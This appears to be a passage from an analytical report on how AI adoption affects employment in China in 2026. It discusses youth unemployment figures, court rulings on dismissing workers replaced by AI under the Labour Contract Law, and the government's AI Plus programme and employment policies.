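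Meanwhile, more people were looking for their first job. A record 12.7 million students were due to graduate in 2026, almost half a million more than in 2025.

Many graduates have prepared for jobs that are in short supply. The number of well-paid jobs they want has not kept up with university enrolment, according to a New York Times report summarised in the Liberty Times' *和AI搶飯碗 中國失業率雪上加霜* (2026). The commentator Li, in *The jobs China is manufacturing*, considers this the main problem and argues that too many people have the wrong credentials. Meanwhile, experts quoted by The Wire China warned that there aren't enough people to fill AI-related jobs.

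AI can contribute to this mismatch. If a company automates its bookkeeping, fewer vacancies match an accounting graduate's degree than when she enrolled, and the missing job can count as evidence for either explanation.

### Youth unemployment in 2026 and earlier years

China's youth unemployment rate started 2026 at 16.3% and fell to 16.1% in February (Husna, 2026, *China Youth Jobless Rate Falls to 8-Month Low*). It rose to 16.9% in March (Reuters in Profit, 2026, *China's youth jobless rate rises to 16.9% in March*), then fell to 16.3% in April and 15.6% in May (Sib-at, 2026, *China Youth Jobless Rate Falls to 11-Month Low*).

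China's youth unemployment rate rose from a low of 14.9% in June to a peak of 18.9% in August, matching the highest level since the statistics bureau began excluding students (Cheng, 2026, *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*). It then fell to 18.0% in September and 17.2% in October, the latest month available.

The rate is seasonal, so each month is best compared with the same month in earlier years. The 2024 and 2025 figures are from 박 (2026), *中, 7월 실업률 '17.9%'로 급등…11개월 만에 최고치*.

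| Month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 13.2% | 14.5% | 14.9% |
| July | 17.1% | 17.8% | 17.9% |
| August | 18.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% |

The youth jobless rates for June and July rose much more from 2024 to 2025 than from 2025 to 2026, although companies used far more AI in 2026. The August rate hardly changed in either year. The September 2026 rate was 18.0%, 0.3 points above the 17.7% that The Standard's *China's youth jobless rate at 17.7 percent in September* reported for 2025. The rate fell through the rest of autumn 2025 and the winter, so it must have been between 16.3% and 17.7% in October 2025. The October 2026 rate was therefore at most 0.9 points higher than a year earlier and may have been slightly lower.

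In July, Zhaopeng Xing, an economist at the bank ANZ, expected the rate to approach 20% within two months. It peaked about a percentage point lower. Xing based his forecast on both weak domestic demand and AI, so the miss doesn't show which he overestimated.

Small changes in the rate represent few people. The bureau's student numbers from 2024 imply that at most about 41 million urban 16-to-24-year-olds were not students. One percentage point is then at most about 410,000 people, and June's 0.4-point rise is at most about 165,000. If just over 1% of the year's graduates had studied further instead of looking for work, that could have hidden a rise of the same size.

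Among people aged 25 to 29, unemployment rose from 6.8% in January to a record 7.7% in March. This fits the ShanghaiTech finding that hiring in jobs exposed to AI fell most steeply where employers wanted one to three years' experience. But the rate had fallen to 7.1% by June and was 7.3% in October. A steadily growing effect of AI would not by itself cause the rate to fall.

Unemployment across the whole urban workforce averaged 5.2% in the first ten months of 2026, the same as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

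### What the unemployment rate misses

These stable figures are weaker evidence against AI job losses than they seem, because people who turn to gig work or stop looking for a job aren't counted as unemployed. Suppose 18 of 100 young people in the labour force are unemployed, and 5 of the others lose their jobs to AI. If 3 of those 5 become delivery riders and 2 stop looking, 18 of the remaining 98 are unemployed, so the rate rises only from 18% to 18.4%.

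*China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026), a survey of Chinese economists' views, reports that they attribute part of the growth in the number of gig workers to AI. The size of that part is unknown.

People who return to the job market raise the unemployment rate while they look for work. Some young people who had moved to Dali, a town in the southwest, to take a break from work are now looking for jobs again, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in EconoTimes' *China’s Youth Joblessness Stands at 18% as Some in Dali Seek Work* (2026). They now count as unemployed, even though no employer has dismissed them.

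Other measures suggest more distress than the headline rate. The unemployment insurance fund paid out 88.1 billion yuan between January and May 2026, about as much as in the same months of 2020, during the pandemic. *China's Crisis Deepens* (Kolo, 2026) cites a leading Chinese economist's estimate that real unemployment is 10.2%, or about 48 million people. Kolo wrote it for a socialist campaign group hostile to the Chinese government. Even if the estimate is right, it gives only the level of unemployment. Linking that unemployment to AI would require evidence that hidden unemployment grew as AI spread, and grew most among people whose work is exposed to AI.

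### AI as a leading or secondary cause

Few economists blame AI for most of today's unemployment. Those who consider it a leading cause focus mainly on entry-level hiring and the next few years. Zhang Dandan, for example, argues that AI is freezing entry-level recruitment, and the main statistical support for this argument is the 10-point hiring gap. The economists in Farquharson's survey disagree about how many jobs AI will create in the long run, but nearly all think it will probably do severe damage to employment in the near term.

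Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, said in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) that China's technology industries may be innovative and productive without creating many jobs. He added that AI could make already slow employment growth worse.

The current figures better support the view that AI is a secondary cause. Experts cited in BFM's *Молодые китайцы сталкиваются с новой конкуренцией из-за ИИ* (2026) ("Young Chinese face new competition because of AI") accepted that AI increases competition for entry-level jobs but thought youth unemployment had other main causes. Citigroup's economists took a similar view in April, before most of the quiet layoffs.

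Experts in the New York Times report said that AI and automation had affected manufacturing and food delivery most and were only beginning to affect office workers. If they are right, automation as a whole could have a larger effect than studies of job advertisements suggest, because exposure scores based on language models leave out robots and delivery drones.

Cai Fang takes a position between the two. According to Yicai, he said in October that AI's effect was not yet visible in global macroeconomic data but was starting to appear in recruitment. That is also the most defensible reading of the Chinese figures. Recruitment can weaken for months before unemployment rises noticeably, particularly if companies leave posts empty instead of dismissing people.

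### Evidence that would separate the causes

The timing so far points to the older causes. The property slump began before ChatGPT. Employment at manufacturers has been shrinking since March 2023, according to the official survey of purchasing managers, while the ShanghaiTech team found almost no gap between jobs exposed to AI and on-site jobs until 2025. The decline started before companies were using AI, so AI can't have caused it, though it may be prolonging it.

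The age gap in unemployment is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it appears. Unemployment among people aged 30 to 59 held at 3.9% from July to October, while the youth rate was more than four times as high. AI could cause this gap by doing entry-level work, but so could an ordinary slump, because companies short of customers usually stop hiring newcomers before they lay off experienced staff.

Comparing work that is more and less exposed to AI would be more informative if researchers followed people instead of job advertisements. They could compare unemployment among accounting and translation graduates with unemployment among nursing and civil engineering graduates, before and after 2025. If AI were the main cause, unemployment should have risen much more in the first two fields. If it rose about equally in all four, weak demand would be the more likely explanation. Researchers would have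 to treat civil engineers separately, because the property slump affects them directly.

Comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that don't would come closest to isolating its effect. Suppose two groups of accounting firms each hired 100 graduates a year, and then sales fell by 10% in both groups. If the firms without AI now hire 80 graduates and those with AI hire 60, that suggests AI accounts for 20 of the 40 jobs lost at the firms with AI.

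This comparison works only if the two groups of companies were otherwise alike. Companies in financial trouble have the strongest reason to adopt AI, and they would have hired fewer graduates anyway. If sales at the adopting companies had fallen by 20%, part of the difference in hiring would be due to lost customers. A convincing study would need companies that adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their finances, such as an order from a parent company, and records of whom each company hired.

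### How automation could weaken demand further

Separating the causes becomes harder still if weak demand itself leads companies to automate. Many Chinese economists fear that the two would then reinforce each other. Farquharson describes the process, which has four steps:

1. Weak demand and diminishing returns on investment squeeze companies' profits.
2. Companies adopt AI to cut costs, with the government's encouragement.
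3. Some workers lose their jobs or move to worse-paid ones, and competition for the remaining jobs holds wages down.
4. Households spend less, so demand and prices weaken further and companies have even more reason to replace workers.

This can happen even when every company acts sensibly. An employer that replaces a clerk with AI keeps all the wages it saves, while hundreds of other businesses share the loss of the clerk's spending. Each company can gain from its own job cuts and still end up worse off once the others have made theirs.

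The total loss in wages depends on how much smaller each round of cuts is than the last. Suppose AI lets companies cut 100 yuan in wages. The workers spend 70 yuan less and cover the other 30 from savings. Businesses that lose those sales cut wages by half as much, or 35 yuan, which reduces spending by another 24.5 yuan. Each wage cut is 35% of the previous one, so the total approaches 154 yuan. It would grow without limit only if each cut were at least as large as the one before.

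The wage loss also depends on what companies do with their savings. If they invest 40 of the first 100 yuan, or pay it to shareholders who spend it, other businesses lose only 30 yuan in sales and the total wage loss is about 123 yuan. China may be especially vulnerable because companies with excess capacity have little reason to invest their savings, and households with little social insurance have good reason to cut spending when they fear for their jobs.

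*The Economic Singularity* (Zhou, 2026) describes Cai Fang's warning that AI could replace jobs and make incomes more unequal, and so hold back growth from both the supply and the demand side. Caixin reported in June that Deutsche Bank had considered the extreme case, in which AI replaces all labour, and concluded that it would create a severe "Keynesian demand trap". Such an economy could produce plenty of goods, but people without wages could not buy them. Normally, when workers are plentiful, wages fall until hiring them is profitable again. But falling wages would not restore employment if software could do every job for less than a person needs to live on.

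There is some evidence for the second step. Workers told Caixin that struggling companies were using AI to maintain output with fewer people. But the process is not yet clearly visible in the economy as a whole. It should raise unemployment from one year to the next, but the average urban unemployment rate was unchanged in 2026.

### Whether productivity and ageing could offset the losses

The main reply is that higher productivity would create demand for more workers, as PwC's forecast assumed. Whether that happens in a particular industry depends on how much more customers buy when companies lower their prices. If AI halves the work that goes into each design, a studio with 10 designers needs twice as many orders to keep them all. If lower prices bring in only 40% more orders, it needs 7 designers. Orders are unlikely to double in most industries when households and companies are cutting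 back. Cai therefore recommends developing services for which demand rises quickly as prices fall.

The gains may also come too late. Cai expects productivity to follow a J-curve, stagnating or dipping while companies reorganise their work and rising only afterwards. Employers can replace workers before then, so the income that was supposed to create new jobs would arrive after the old jobs were lost.

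Evidence on the size of AI's productivity gains is mixed. Fang and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant raised customer service workers' productivity by about 15%, with the largest gains among the less experienced. This suggests AI could make beginners more worth hiring, but employers could also use the gain to hire fewer of them. Fang and colleagues also cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise American productivity by only 0.5–0.9% over a decade. He based that estimate on adoption patterns at the time, before companies introduced AI agents in 2026, so the real effect could be considerably larger.

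Fang and colleagues found that wages in Chinese cities were 0.2–0.3% higher for every additional 1,000 AI job ads in the city. Women gained 0.5–0.7%, mostly in service jobs that AI complements, and men had no measurable gain. So AI hiring can benefit people outside the AI industry, which people who make the demand argument tend to overlook. But the effect is small, and the wage data end in 2022, before generative AI could have much affected Chinese employers.

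Companies could also respond to higher productivity by shortening hours instead of cutting jobs. Employees of Chinese companies worked an average of 48.3 hours a week in September 2026, according to Now財經台's *【中國經濟】9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026). At 40 hours a week, the same work would require about 21% more people. Some of the economists in Farquharson's survey warn that companies will cut jobs rather than hours, and average hours rose slightly from August to September.

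Ageing may also offset job losses from AI. As the population shrinks, AI may take over jobs that employers would otherwise struggle to fill, and some experts expect unemployment to fall in the long run. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced as they adapt* cites projections that China will have fewer than two working-age adults to support each older person by 2050.

This argument is stronger for the 2040s than for 2026, when the number of graduates is still rising. Retirements help graduates only if employers fill the vacancies, and a retiring manager's job is rarely open to a beginner. Farquharson adds that ageing could itself encourage companies to automate and limit demand for services, which would have to create most of the new jobs. According to Guo and Jia (2026), in *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, Cai recommends wider income support. This would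 take effect sooner, because people who lose their wages could keep spending.

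## When Chinese law allows an employer to dismiss a worker replaced by AI

A Chinese company may hand an employee's work to AI, but this rarely gives it a lawful reason to dismiss the employee. Courts in several cities have ruled against companies that dismissed workers for this reason. But the penalty is usually modest, and the rules help long-serving permanent staff more than the young people in Bloomberg's report.

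### Individual dismissals and mass layoffs

The Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, lets an employer end a contract on its own initiative only for listed reasons. Companies that replace people with AI usually rely on the third item of Article 40. It applies when the objective circumstances behind the contract have changed so much that the parties can no longer perform it and they have discussed amending it without reaching agreement. The employer must give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay, and must tell the trade union its reasons in advance. China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* (2012) gives the law's text in Chinese and English.

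Article 41 covers mass layoffs, meaning those of at least 20 people or at least 10% of the workforce. The company must explain the situation to the union or to all staff 30 days ahead, listen to their opinions and report its plan to the labour authorities. It must give priority to keeping people with long or open-ended contracts and sole earners who support children or elderly relatives. If it recruits again within six months, it must notify the people it laid off and prefer them to equally suitable applicants.

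A company that makes smaller cuts avoids these duties. In the earlier example, a company with 5,000 employees cuts 60 people from one department. It has to report the plan if it dismisses them all at once, but it could avoid this by dismissing them in four batches of 15. Each batch would be below both thresholds, and Article 41 sets no period over which to add the batches together. A court might still treat them as a single layoff, but a worker would first have to bring a case and show that the batches were connected.

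Dismissing workers in small batches has a legal drawback, though. Article 41 lists major technological innovation as a ground for mass layoffs if the company still needs to cut staff after amending contracts. Article 40 doesn't mention technology. Chen Shiyuan, a judge at the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court, interprets its "objective circumstances" as excluding the grounds for mass layoffs, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了* (2026) ("'AI replaced the job' is no shield for unlawful dismissal").

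On that reading, a company may be able to dismiss 60 people because of AI but not 15. To stay below the threshold lawfully, it has to use the usual methods of quiet layoffs, which are persuading employees to leave or waiting for their contracts to expire.

### The Beijing and Hangzhou cases

On 26 December 2025, Beijing's labour bureau published its typical arbitration cases of the year. One concerned a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand for a technology company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to AI-driven collection and abolished his department. At the end of that year it dismissed him under Article 40.

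Workers and employers must take such disputes to arbitration before they can go to court. Liu won at arbitration, and the company then lost in two courts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). ChinaTalk reports that the company had to pay him 791,815 yuan. If all of that was double compensation for about 15 and a half years' service, Liu earned roughly 25,500 yuan a month.

The second case involved Zhou, a quality assurance supervisor who joined a Hangzhou technology company in November 2022 on 25,000 yuan a month. He checked large language models' answers and filtered out illegal content and private information. Language models later took over this work. The company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan, a 40% pay cut, and ended his contract when he refused.

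Zhou won in arbitration. The company sued in August 2025 and lost in the district court and again on appeal. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case on 28 April 2026, shortly before International Workers' Day, according to *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), a Xinhua report reposted by the Hangzhou government.

The sums in this case are hard to reconcile. Xinhua reports that the company offered Zhou 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, the court ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan for unlawful dismissal "and related losses". Zhou had worked there for less than three years, so double compensation alone would have been at most 150,000 yuan, and the award must have covered something more. Neither report makes clear whether the award was in addition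 to the company's offer.

### Later rulings in Guangzhou and Yantai

In June 2026 the Guangzhou court published details of a case in which the arbitrators had ruled for the employer. A technology company had introduced AI drawing tools and abolished the job of a graphic designer surnamed Wei, who had worked there for just over three years. It paid him about 41,000 yuan in severance and notice pay. A district court awarded him about 35,000 yuan more, and the Guangzhou court upheld the award.

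The company still employed designers who handled whole projects. It claimed to have offered Wei such a job orally but had no proof, and Wei told the court he would have accepted it. China Youth Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026) ("Company cuts staff because 'AI replaced the job', worker wins double compensation") also reports that the company never trained him to design with AI. Sixth Tone and China Daily describe a very similar Guangzhou ruling, which may be the same case, and date it to 2024.

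The most recent ruling comes from Yantai, in Shandong province. The local news site 水母网 reported it on 21 November in *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026) ("Dismissing an employee on the pretext that an intelligent system replaced the job"). A company had told Kang, a cashier since 2015, that its increasingly automated finance system made the cashier post unnecessary. It had judged Kang unsuitable for every vacancy before their talks began, and during the talks it said it would not pursue a transfer. The company's union objected in writing. The court awarded Kang 78,000 yuan on top of the severance the company had paid.

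The Yantai court also questioned whether automation had caused the dismissal. The company's documents showed how it had decided to reorganise, but not that the new system required it to abolish the post. Others in the finance department were still working as before. An employer that blames AI may therefore have to prove that AI replaced the worker, which would make AI less useful as a pretext.

### Why adopting AI does not count as an outside change

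The Beijing arbitrators applied a local guideline from April 2024. It defines a major change as one that the parties could not have foreseen when they signed the contract and that makes the main terms impossible, excessively costly or plainly unfair to perform. Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确* (2025) ("Employee dismissed after AI replaced the job, Beijing arbitration case makes clear") lists the typical examples: natural disasters, and changes in law or policy that force a company to move, stop production or switch to other products.

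The arbitrators classed AI differently because the company had chosen to adopt it to stay competitive. A business can expect technology to change and plan for it. They reasoned that the company had shifted an ordinary business risk onto Liu by dismissing him.

The Hangzhou court reasoned similarly. It found that the company was neither downsizing nor in difficulty, and that Zhou's contract had not become "impossible to continue" (Swezey, 2026, *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*, Bloomberg). The presiding judge, Shi Guoqiang, concluded that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper.

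Foreseeability is the weaker part of this argument. Zhou's employer hired him to check language models, so it could easily have expected them to improve. But when Liu was hired in 2009, few mapping companies could have foreseen that AI would do his job. The arbitrators' reasoning works only if technological change in general counts as foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted this particular change.

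Adopting AI could also become less voluntary over time, if every competitor uses it and a company can't survive without it. Judge Chen allowed for this, saying courts "cannot generalise" about AI and must ask whether its replacement of people in a particular industry and job has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The work must also have disappeared permanently, with no realistic way to keep the employee through training or a transfer. None of the four companies met such a test.

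The reasoning in the Hangzhou case also gives employers a legal motive not to mention AI. Chinese law recognises serious business difficulties as a ground for mass layoffs, so a company with real losses has a stronger legal case if it cites them. Chinese companies also have political reasons to explain cuts in financial terms.

### What the employer must offer first

In June, Bloomberg summarised the rulings as requiring companies to retrain or reassign workers before dismissing them, but the law requires less. Article 40 requires training or a new post before an employer dismisses someone for incompetence, and an offer of other work before it dismisses someone who can't return to their old job after an illness or an injury outside work. After a major change in circumstances, the employer only has to discuss amending the contract with the worker before dismissing them.

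Under the courts' rulings, however, an employer that has tried neither training nor a transfer will struggle to show that it could not continue the contract. Discussing only the size of the payoff, as Wei's company did, doesn't count as consultation about amending the contract. An offer must also be reasonable, and the Hangzhou court held that a 40% pay cut was not. The Yantai judges added that a transfer must not greatly increase the workload or be a disguised way to force the worker out.

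Jiang Xiaotong, Zhou's lawyer, expects courts to examine whether circumstances changed in the legal sense, whether the employer negotiated fairly, and whether it offered training and reassignment. A company that prepares properly could meet the last two tests. The first is harder to meet because replacing a worker with AI is the company's own decision, and consultation doesn't make it an outside event.

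An employer might instead argue that someone who can't work with AI tools is incompetent. It would then have to train or transfer that person and show that they still couldn't do the job.

### What a dismissal costs

Severance is one month's pay for each year of service, based on the worker's average pay over the previous 12 months. A remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one adds half a month's pay. Article 87, which CECC's *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* reproduces in Chinese, doubles this amount if the dismissal is unlawful. (CECC is a United States government commission that monitors China.)

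A worker with exactly six years' service and a salary of 15,000 yuan a month would receive:

| How the job ends | Calculation | Payment (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful dismissal under Article 40, with 30 days' notice | 6 × 15,000 | 90,000 |
| Lawful dismissal under Article 40, without notice | 6 × 15,000 + 15,000 | 105,000 |
| Unlawful dismissal | 2 × 6 × 15,000 | 180,000 |
| The company proposes that she leave, and she agrees | 6 × 15,000 | 90,000 |
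| She resigns of her own accord | none | 0 |

If the company has already paid 90,000 yuan in severance, a court that finds the dismissal unlawful awards only the remaining 90,000. The worker can instead ask for her job back, and the company must then continue the contract unless that has become impossible.

The last two rows show why the wording of the departure documents matters, since the company may have persuaded her to leave in both cases. If the documents record an agreement that the company proposed, she gets 90,000 yuan and can bargain for more by pointing out that an unlawful dismissal would cost the company 180,000. If she signs an ordinary resignation letter, she gets nothing. People who resign because the employer withheld wages or failed to provide the agreed working conditions are still entitled to severance, but they may have to prove what the employer did.

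Severance is capped for people who earn more than three times the local average wage. Their payment is based on three times that average, for at most 12 years of service. The 12-year limit doesn't apply to lower earners. Suppose an engineer has earned 50,000 yuan a month for 15 years in a city where the average is 10,000. Without the cap, severance would be 750,000 yuan. With it, the engineer receives 12 × 30,000, or 360,000 yuan, and twice that if the dismissal is unlawful. The worker in the table would reach the cap only if the local average were below 5,000 yuan.

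The double payment deters companies only if enough workers claim it. A losing employer owes more than ordinary severance, contrary to what ChinaTalk's Zhihu users suggested, but they had a point about incentives. If a company pays its dismissed workers nothing, and one in three goes to arbitration and wins 180,000 yuan, the average cost is 60,000 yuan per worker, compared with 90,000 for lawful severance. The labour authorities can order a company to pay overdue severance, and to add 50–100% if it misses their deadline, but someone usually has to alert them first.

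### Whom the rules protect poorly

The law covers only people in an employment relationship with the company that dismisses them. This excludes many of the workers AI has affected most, such as short-drama actors and crew members whom studios book for a few days at a time.

An agency worker's legal employer is the agency. If the company where they work no longer needs them, the agency must keep paying them until their contract ends, but only the local minimum wage while they have no assignment. Workers who earned much more than that have a strong reason to resign, which means giving up severance. The law restricts agency work to temporary, auxiliary and substitute positions, but auxiliary positions can include any work outside a company's main business. Part-time workers paid by the hour have even less protection, since either side can end the arrangement at any time without compensation.

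An employer needs no reason to let a fixed-term contract expire, but it still owes severance unless the employee has turned down a renewal on the same or better terms. After two consecutive fixed-term contracts, or ten years of service, an employee who wants to stay can generally insist on an open-ended contract. An employer therefore has the most freedom to let a worker go when the first contract ends. Many workers at that stage are in their first or second job.

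Young workers are also cheaper to dismiss. A graduate who has earned 8,000 yuan a month for a year can claim 8,000 yuan in severance, or 16,000 if the dismissal was unlawful. Few people would go through arbitration and two courts for another 8,000 yuan. In a mass layoff, employers must also favour keeping people with long or open-ended contracts, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

These rules don't help graduates who haven't been hired, because they have no contract to enforce. Even if the rulings stopped every AI-related dismissal in China, the gap in job advertisements could remain unchanged.

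### How far the published cases bind other courts

The Beijing and Hangzhou decisions do not bind courts elsewhere in China, although news reports describe them as precedents. Labour bureaus and courts, including the Supreme People's Court, publish "typical cases" to show how they want similar disputes resolved. That court's president, Zhang Jun, prefers to convey judicial policy through such cases because formal interpretations take longer to draft, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases*.

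A Beijing lawyer told ChinaTalk that the Liu case would serve as a reference locally and could influence arbitrators in other provinces, especially in the north. But the definition of a major change that decided the case comes from a Beijing guideline, and other places may word theirs differently. A worker can also lose on facts like these, at least in the first round, as Wei did in arbitration. Still, the courts in all four cases reached the same result, so a company that relies on Article 40 to dismiss a worker replaced by AI now takes a considerable risk.

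More disputes are coming. Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 labour cases in 2025, up 62% from 2024. Most probably had nothing to do with AI, but the courts reported a growing number involving AI and big data. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) describes growing calls for a comprehensive legal framework for AI. Lawyers disagree about whether dismissals need new rules. Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that the existing provision fits AI badly and wants the law to require employers to find other work for displaced employees. Hong Guibin, a Shanghai employment lawyer, told China Youth Daily that the law has no gap here and that courts only need to apply it to new facts.

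### Whether strict rules slow adoption or hiring

Employers can object that these rules punish them for modernising. Chinese companies' profits are under pressure, according to Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). A company that can't reduce its staff gains less from AI than a foreign competitor that can. It may also use agencies and short contracts instead of hiring permanent employees it might not need in two years.

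Judge Chen replies that the courts accept companies' right to adopt AI and only expect those that profit from it to look after the people it displaces. The sums support her first point. If AI can do the work of the employee who earns 15,000 yuan a month for 3,000 yuan, replacing her saves 12,000 yuan a month. The company would recover lawful severance of 90,000 yuan in seven and a half months, and the double payment in 15. That cost may delay a dismissal but is unlikely to stop a company from adopting AI.

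For the same reason, the rules are unlikely to save many jobs that AI can do much more cheaply, and mainly compensate the people who lose them.

The objection about hiring is stronger. The cost of letting a new graduate go after a year is too small to deter many employers from hiring by itself. But a company that wants fewer staff can either dismiss experienced people, at a cost that rises with every year of service, or stop recruiting, which requires no severance. The stricter courts are about dismissals, the more attractive a hiring freeze becomes. Comparing entry-level recruitment before and after the rulings, in cities where courts took different positions, would show whether companies are responding this way.

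## How the Chinese government promotes AI while trying to protect jobs

Courts can help workers only after a company dismisses them, but the government can act earlier because it influences how fast companies adopt AI and pays for some of the help displaced workers receive. In October 2026 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, twice told officials to implement the AI Plus programme in full, according to 第一财经's reports of 9 and 21 October. Two days after the second order, the State Council published a document on limiting the damage to jobs, which has no numerical targets, unlike AI Plus.

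### The AI Plus targets and what counts as adoption

AI Plus began in August 2025 with the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The programme covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It aims to raise the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The think tank MERICS calls the targets "lofty".

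The State Council applied both percentages to devices and agents, although USSC, the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, describes the 70% as a target for key sectors. The devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots and wearables. A family that replaces its old phones and a company that gives an accountant's work to an agent could therefore both help to meet the target, though replacing the phones wouldn't affect anyone's job.

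USSC also points out that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration. Officials and state media have since published several widely differing percentages. The highest comes from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, in Economic Information Daily's *从“用得上”到“用得好”* (2026) ("From usable to useful"). The others are from Xinhua's *智能体加速落地* (2026) ("AI agents spread faster") and Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) ("A digital wave reshapes every industry").

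| What is measured | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI penetration in key industries | over 80% | Economic Information Daily |
| Companies using AI agents, first half of 2026 | 40.3% (17.3% at the end of 2024) | Xinhua |
| Key uses of AI in larger manufacturers, first half of 2026 | 34.2% | Economic Daily |
| Larger manufacturers using large AI models, September 2026 | 10.6% | Economic Daily |

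AI adoption in China has either already passed 70% or is less than a sixth of the way there, depending on the measure. These figures can be consistent. For example, if ten factories each have ten processes in which AI would be useful, and eight of the factories use AI in a total of 34 processes, adoption is 80% by factory and 34% by process.

The 10.6% figure is the most relevant to office jobs, because large models are the kind of AI that can write, translate and program. If it is right, much of AI's effect on manufacturers' office staff is probably still to come.

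### How ministries and local governments promote AI

The planning agency works at three levels, its official Wang Ruomeng said in Economic Information Daily. It picks individual uses of AI to serve as models, starting with dangerous, dirty or exhausting work such as mining and emergency rescue. It helps whole industries obtain computing power, data and technical standards. It also writes the policies that connect these efforts. More than 30 national pilot bases let companies test AI before they pay to install it. One in Jinan, for industrial software, plans 20 demonstration projects for other companies to copy.

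Local governments write their own plans to carry out the programme. Shandong has chosen 18 types of high-value AI use in manufacturing. In its five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the Chongqing municipal government adopted the national 90% target for 2030 and set a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industries.

As part of this effort, the industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies began a drive in June to make it possible to deploy tens of thousands of humanoid robots by the end of 2026. The first are already working in textile, car and electronics factories, according to Economic Information Daily's *“人工智能+”行动全面实施* (2026) ("Full implementation of AI Plus"). Textile factories employ many people for routine manual work, and in October the State Council asked for caution in industries of that kind.

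### The unemployment goal

The government also aims to keep urban unemployment at about 5.5%. The rate averaged 5.2% in the first ten months of 2026, so by this measure AI Plus has not yet conflicted with the employment goal.

The number of unemployed people in cities could rise by about 1.5 million, out of an urban labour force of roughly 500 million, before the overall rate reached 5.5%. Young people make up so little of that labour force that their unemployment could rise a great deal without endangering the goal. Each percentage point of youth unemployment represents at most about 410,000 people, so the youth rate would have to rise by more than 3.5 points to bring the overall rate to 5.5%, if nothing else changed.

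A second goal is to avoid large-scale unemployment. In June the State Council published its employment plan for 2026–30, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), which makes this the "bottom line" and promises a job for at least one person in every household where nobody works. Neither commitment covers a graduate who can't find a first job but lives with employed parents.

### The official response before October

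At a briefing on 27 January, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised a document on AI's effect on jobs (Li, 2026, *New policies seek to boost employment*). It also announced five training drives for the year, including one in AI skills (Huanqiu, 2026, *聚焦稳就业保权益*, "Stabilising jobs and protecting rights").

Public pressure increased on 11 June, when the Workers' Daily, the newspaper of China's official trade union federation, published an editorial calling for a "dam" to protect workers' rights against the wave of AI. The newspaper asked for stricter labour standards, closer supervision of algorithms and a greater say for unions. It argued that companies should be cautious about adopting AI only to reduce their use of labour, and that such decisions "should not be left entirely to market forces".

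Bloomberg called the editorial unusually blunt and said the government had reportedly begun warning employers, especially technology companies, not to cut jobs as they adopted AI. The report named no officials, companies or penalties, so it is hard to judge how much the warnings mattered. They may have done more to change how companies cut staff than to prevent the cuts, because letting contracts lapse attracts less attention than dismissing people.

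The employment plan followed on 17 June. Huang reported in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* that it combined new jobs in AI with support for employment in labour-intensive industries. Zou (2026) reported in *China to streamline its employment structure* that the State Council also wanted to match people to jobs more efficiently and use AI to help entrepreneurs. In September the industry ministry published an AI plan for the software industry. 第一财经 described the plan as promoting "employment-friendly" growth.

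### The October 2026 employment opinions

The document promised in January came out on 23 October. Its full name is *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026), or "Opinions on adapting to the development of AI technology and helping to build an employment-friendly form of development". It contains 18 tasks in six areas. These are the main ones for people whose jobs are at risk:

| Subject | What the State Council wants | How firm it is |
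|---|---|---|
| Labour-intensive industries | Care over the scope, intensity and pace of AI, to disrupt as few workers as possible | General instruction without limits or thresholds |
| Buffer periods | Companies give early warning and help staff change jobs before large-scale adoption | Voluntary |
| Employment risk | Officials assess AI projects that could cost many jobs | Required in some project reviews, otherwise as circumstances allow |
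| Retraining | AI courses for graduates, migrant workers and unemployed people | Local governments choose the amount |
| Income distribution | Pay that rewards knowledge and skill, and wider sharing of AI's benefits | Guidance to companies |
| Social security | More flexible workers in the employee pension scheme, and wider trials of injury insurance | Encouragement, with no date for extending the trials |

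The opinions are instructions to ministries and provincial governments, not a law, so a dismissed worker can't sue an employer for ignoring them. None of the 18 tasks has a budget or a deadline, but the State Council names existing sources of money. These include two national investment funds that support AI companies and start-ups, and a loan programme for companies that keep or add staff. The State Council promises displaced workers advice, training and unemployment benefits under existing rules.

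Farquharson nevertheless considers the passage on labour-intensive industries significant. Earlier official documents discussed the risks to employment, but no body this senior had called so clearly for slower adoption. Other parts repeated ideas from the State Council's AI Plus document, which had already proposed using AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and directing innovation towards areas that create many jobs.

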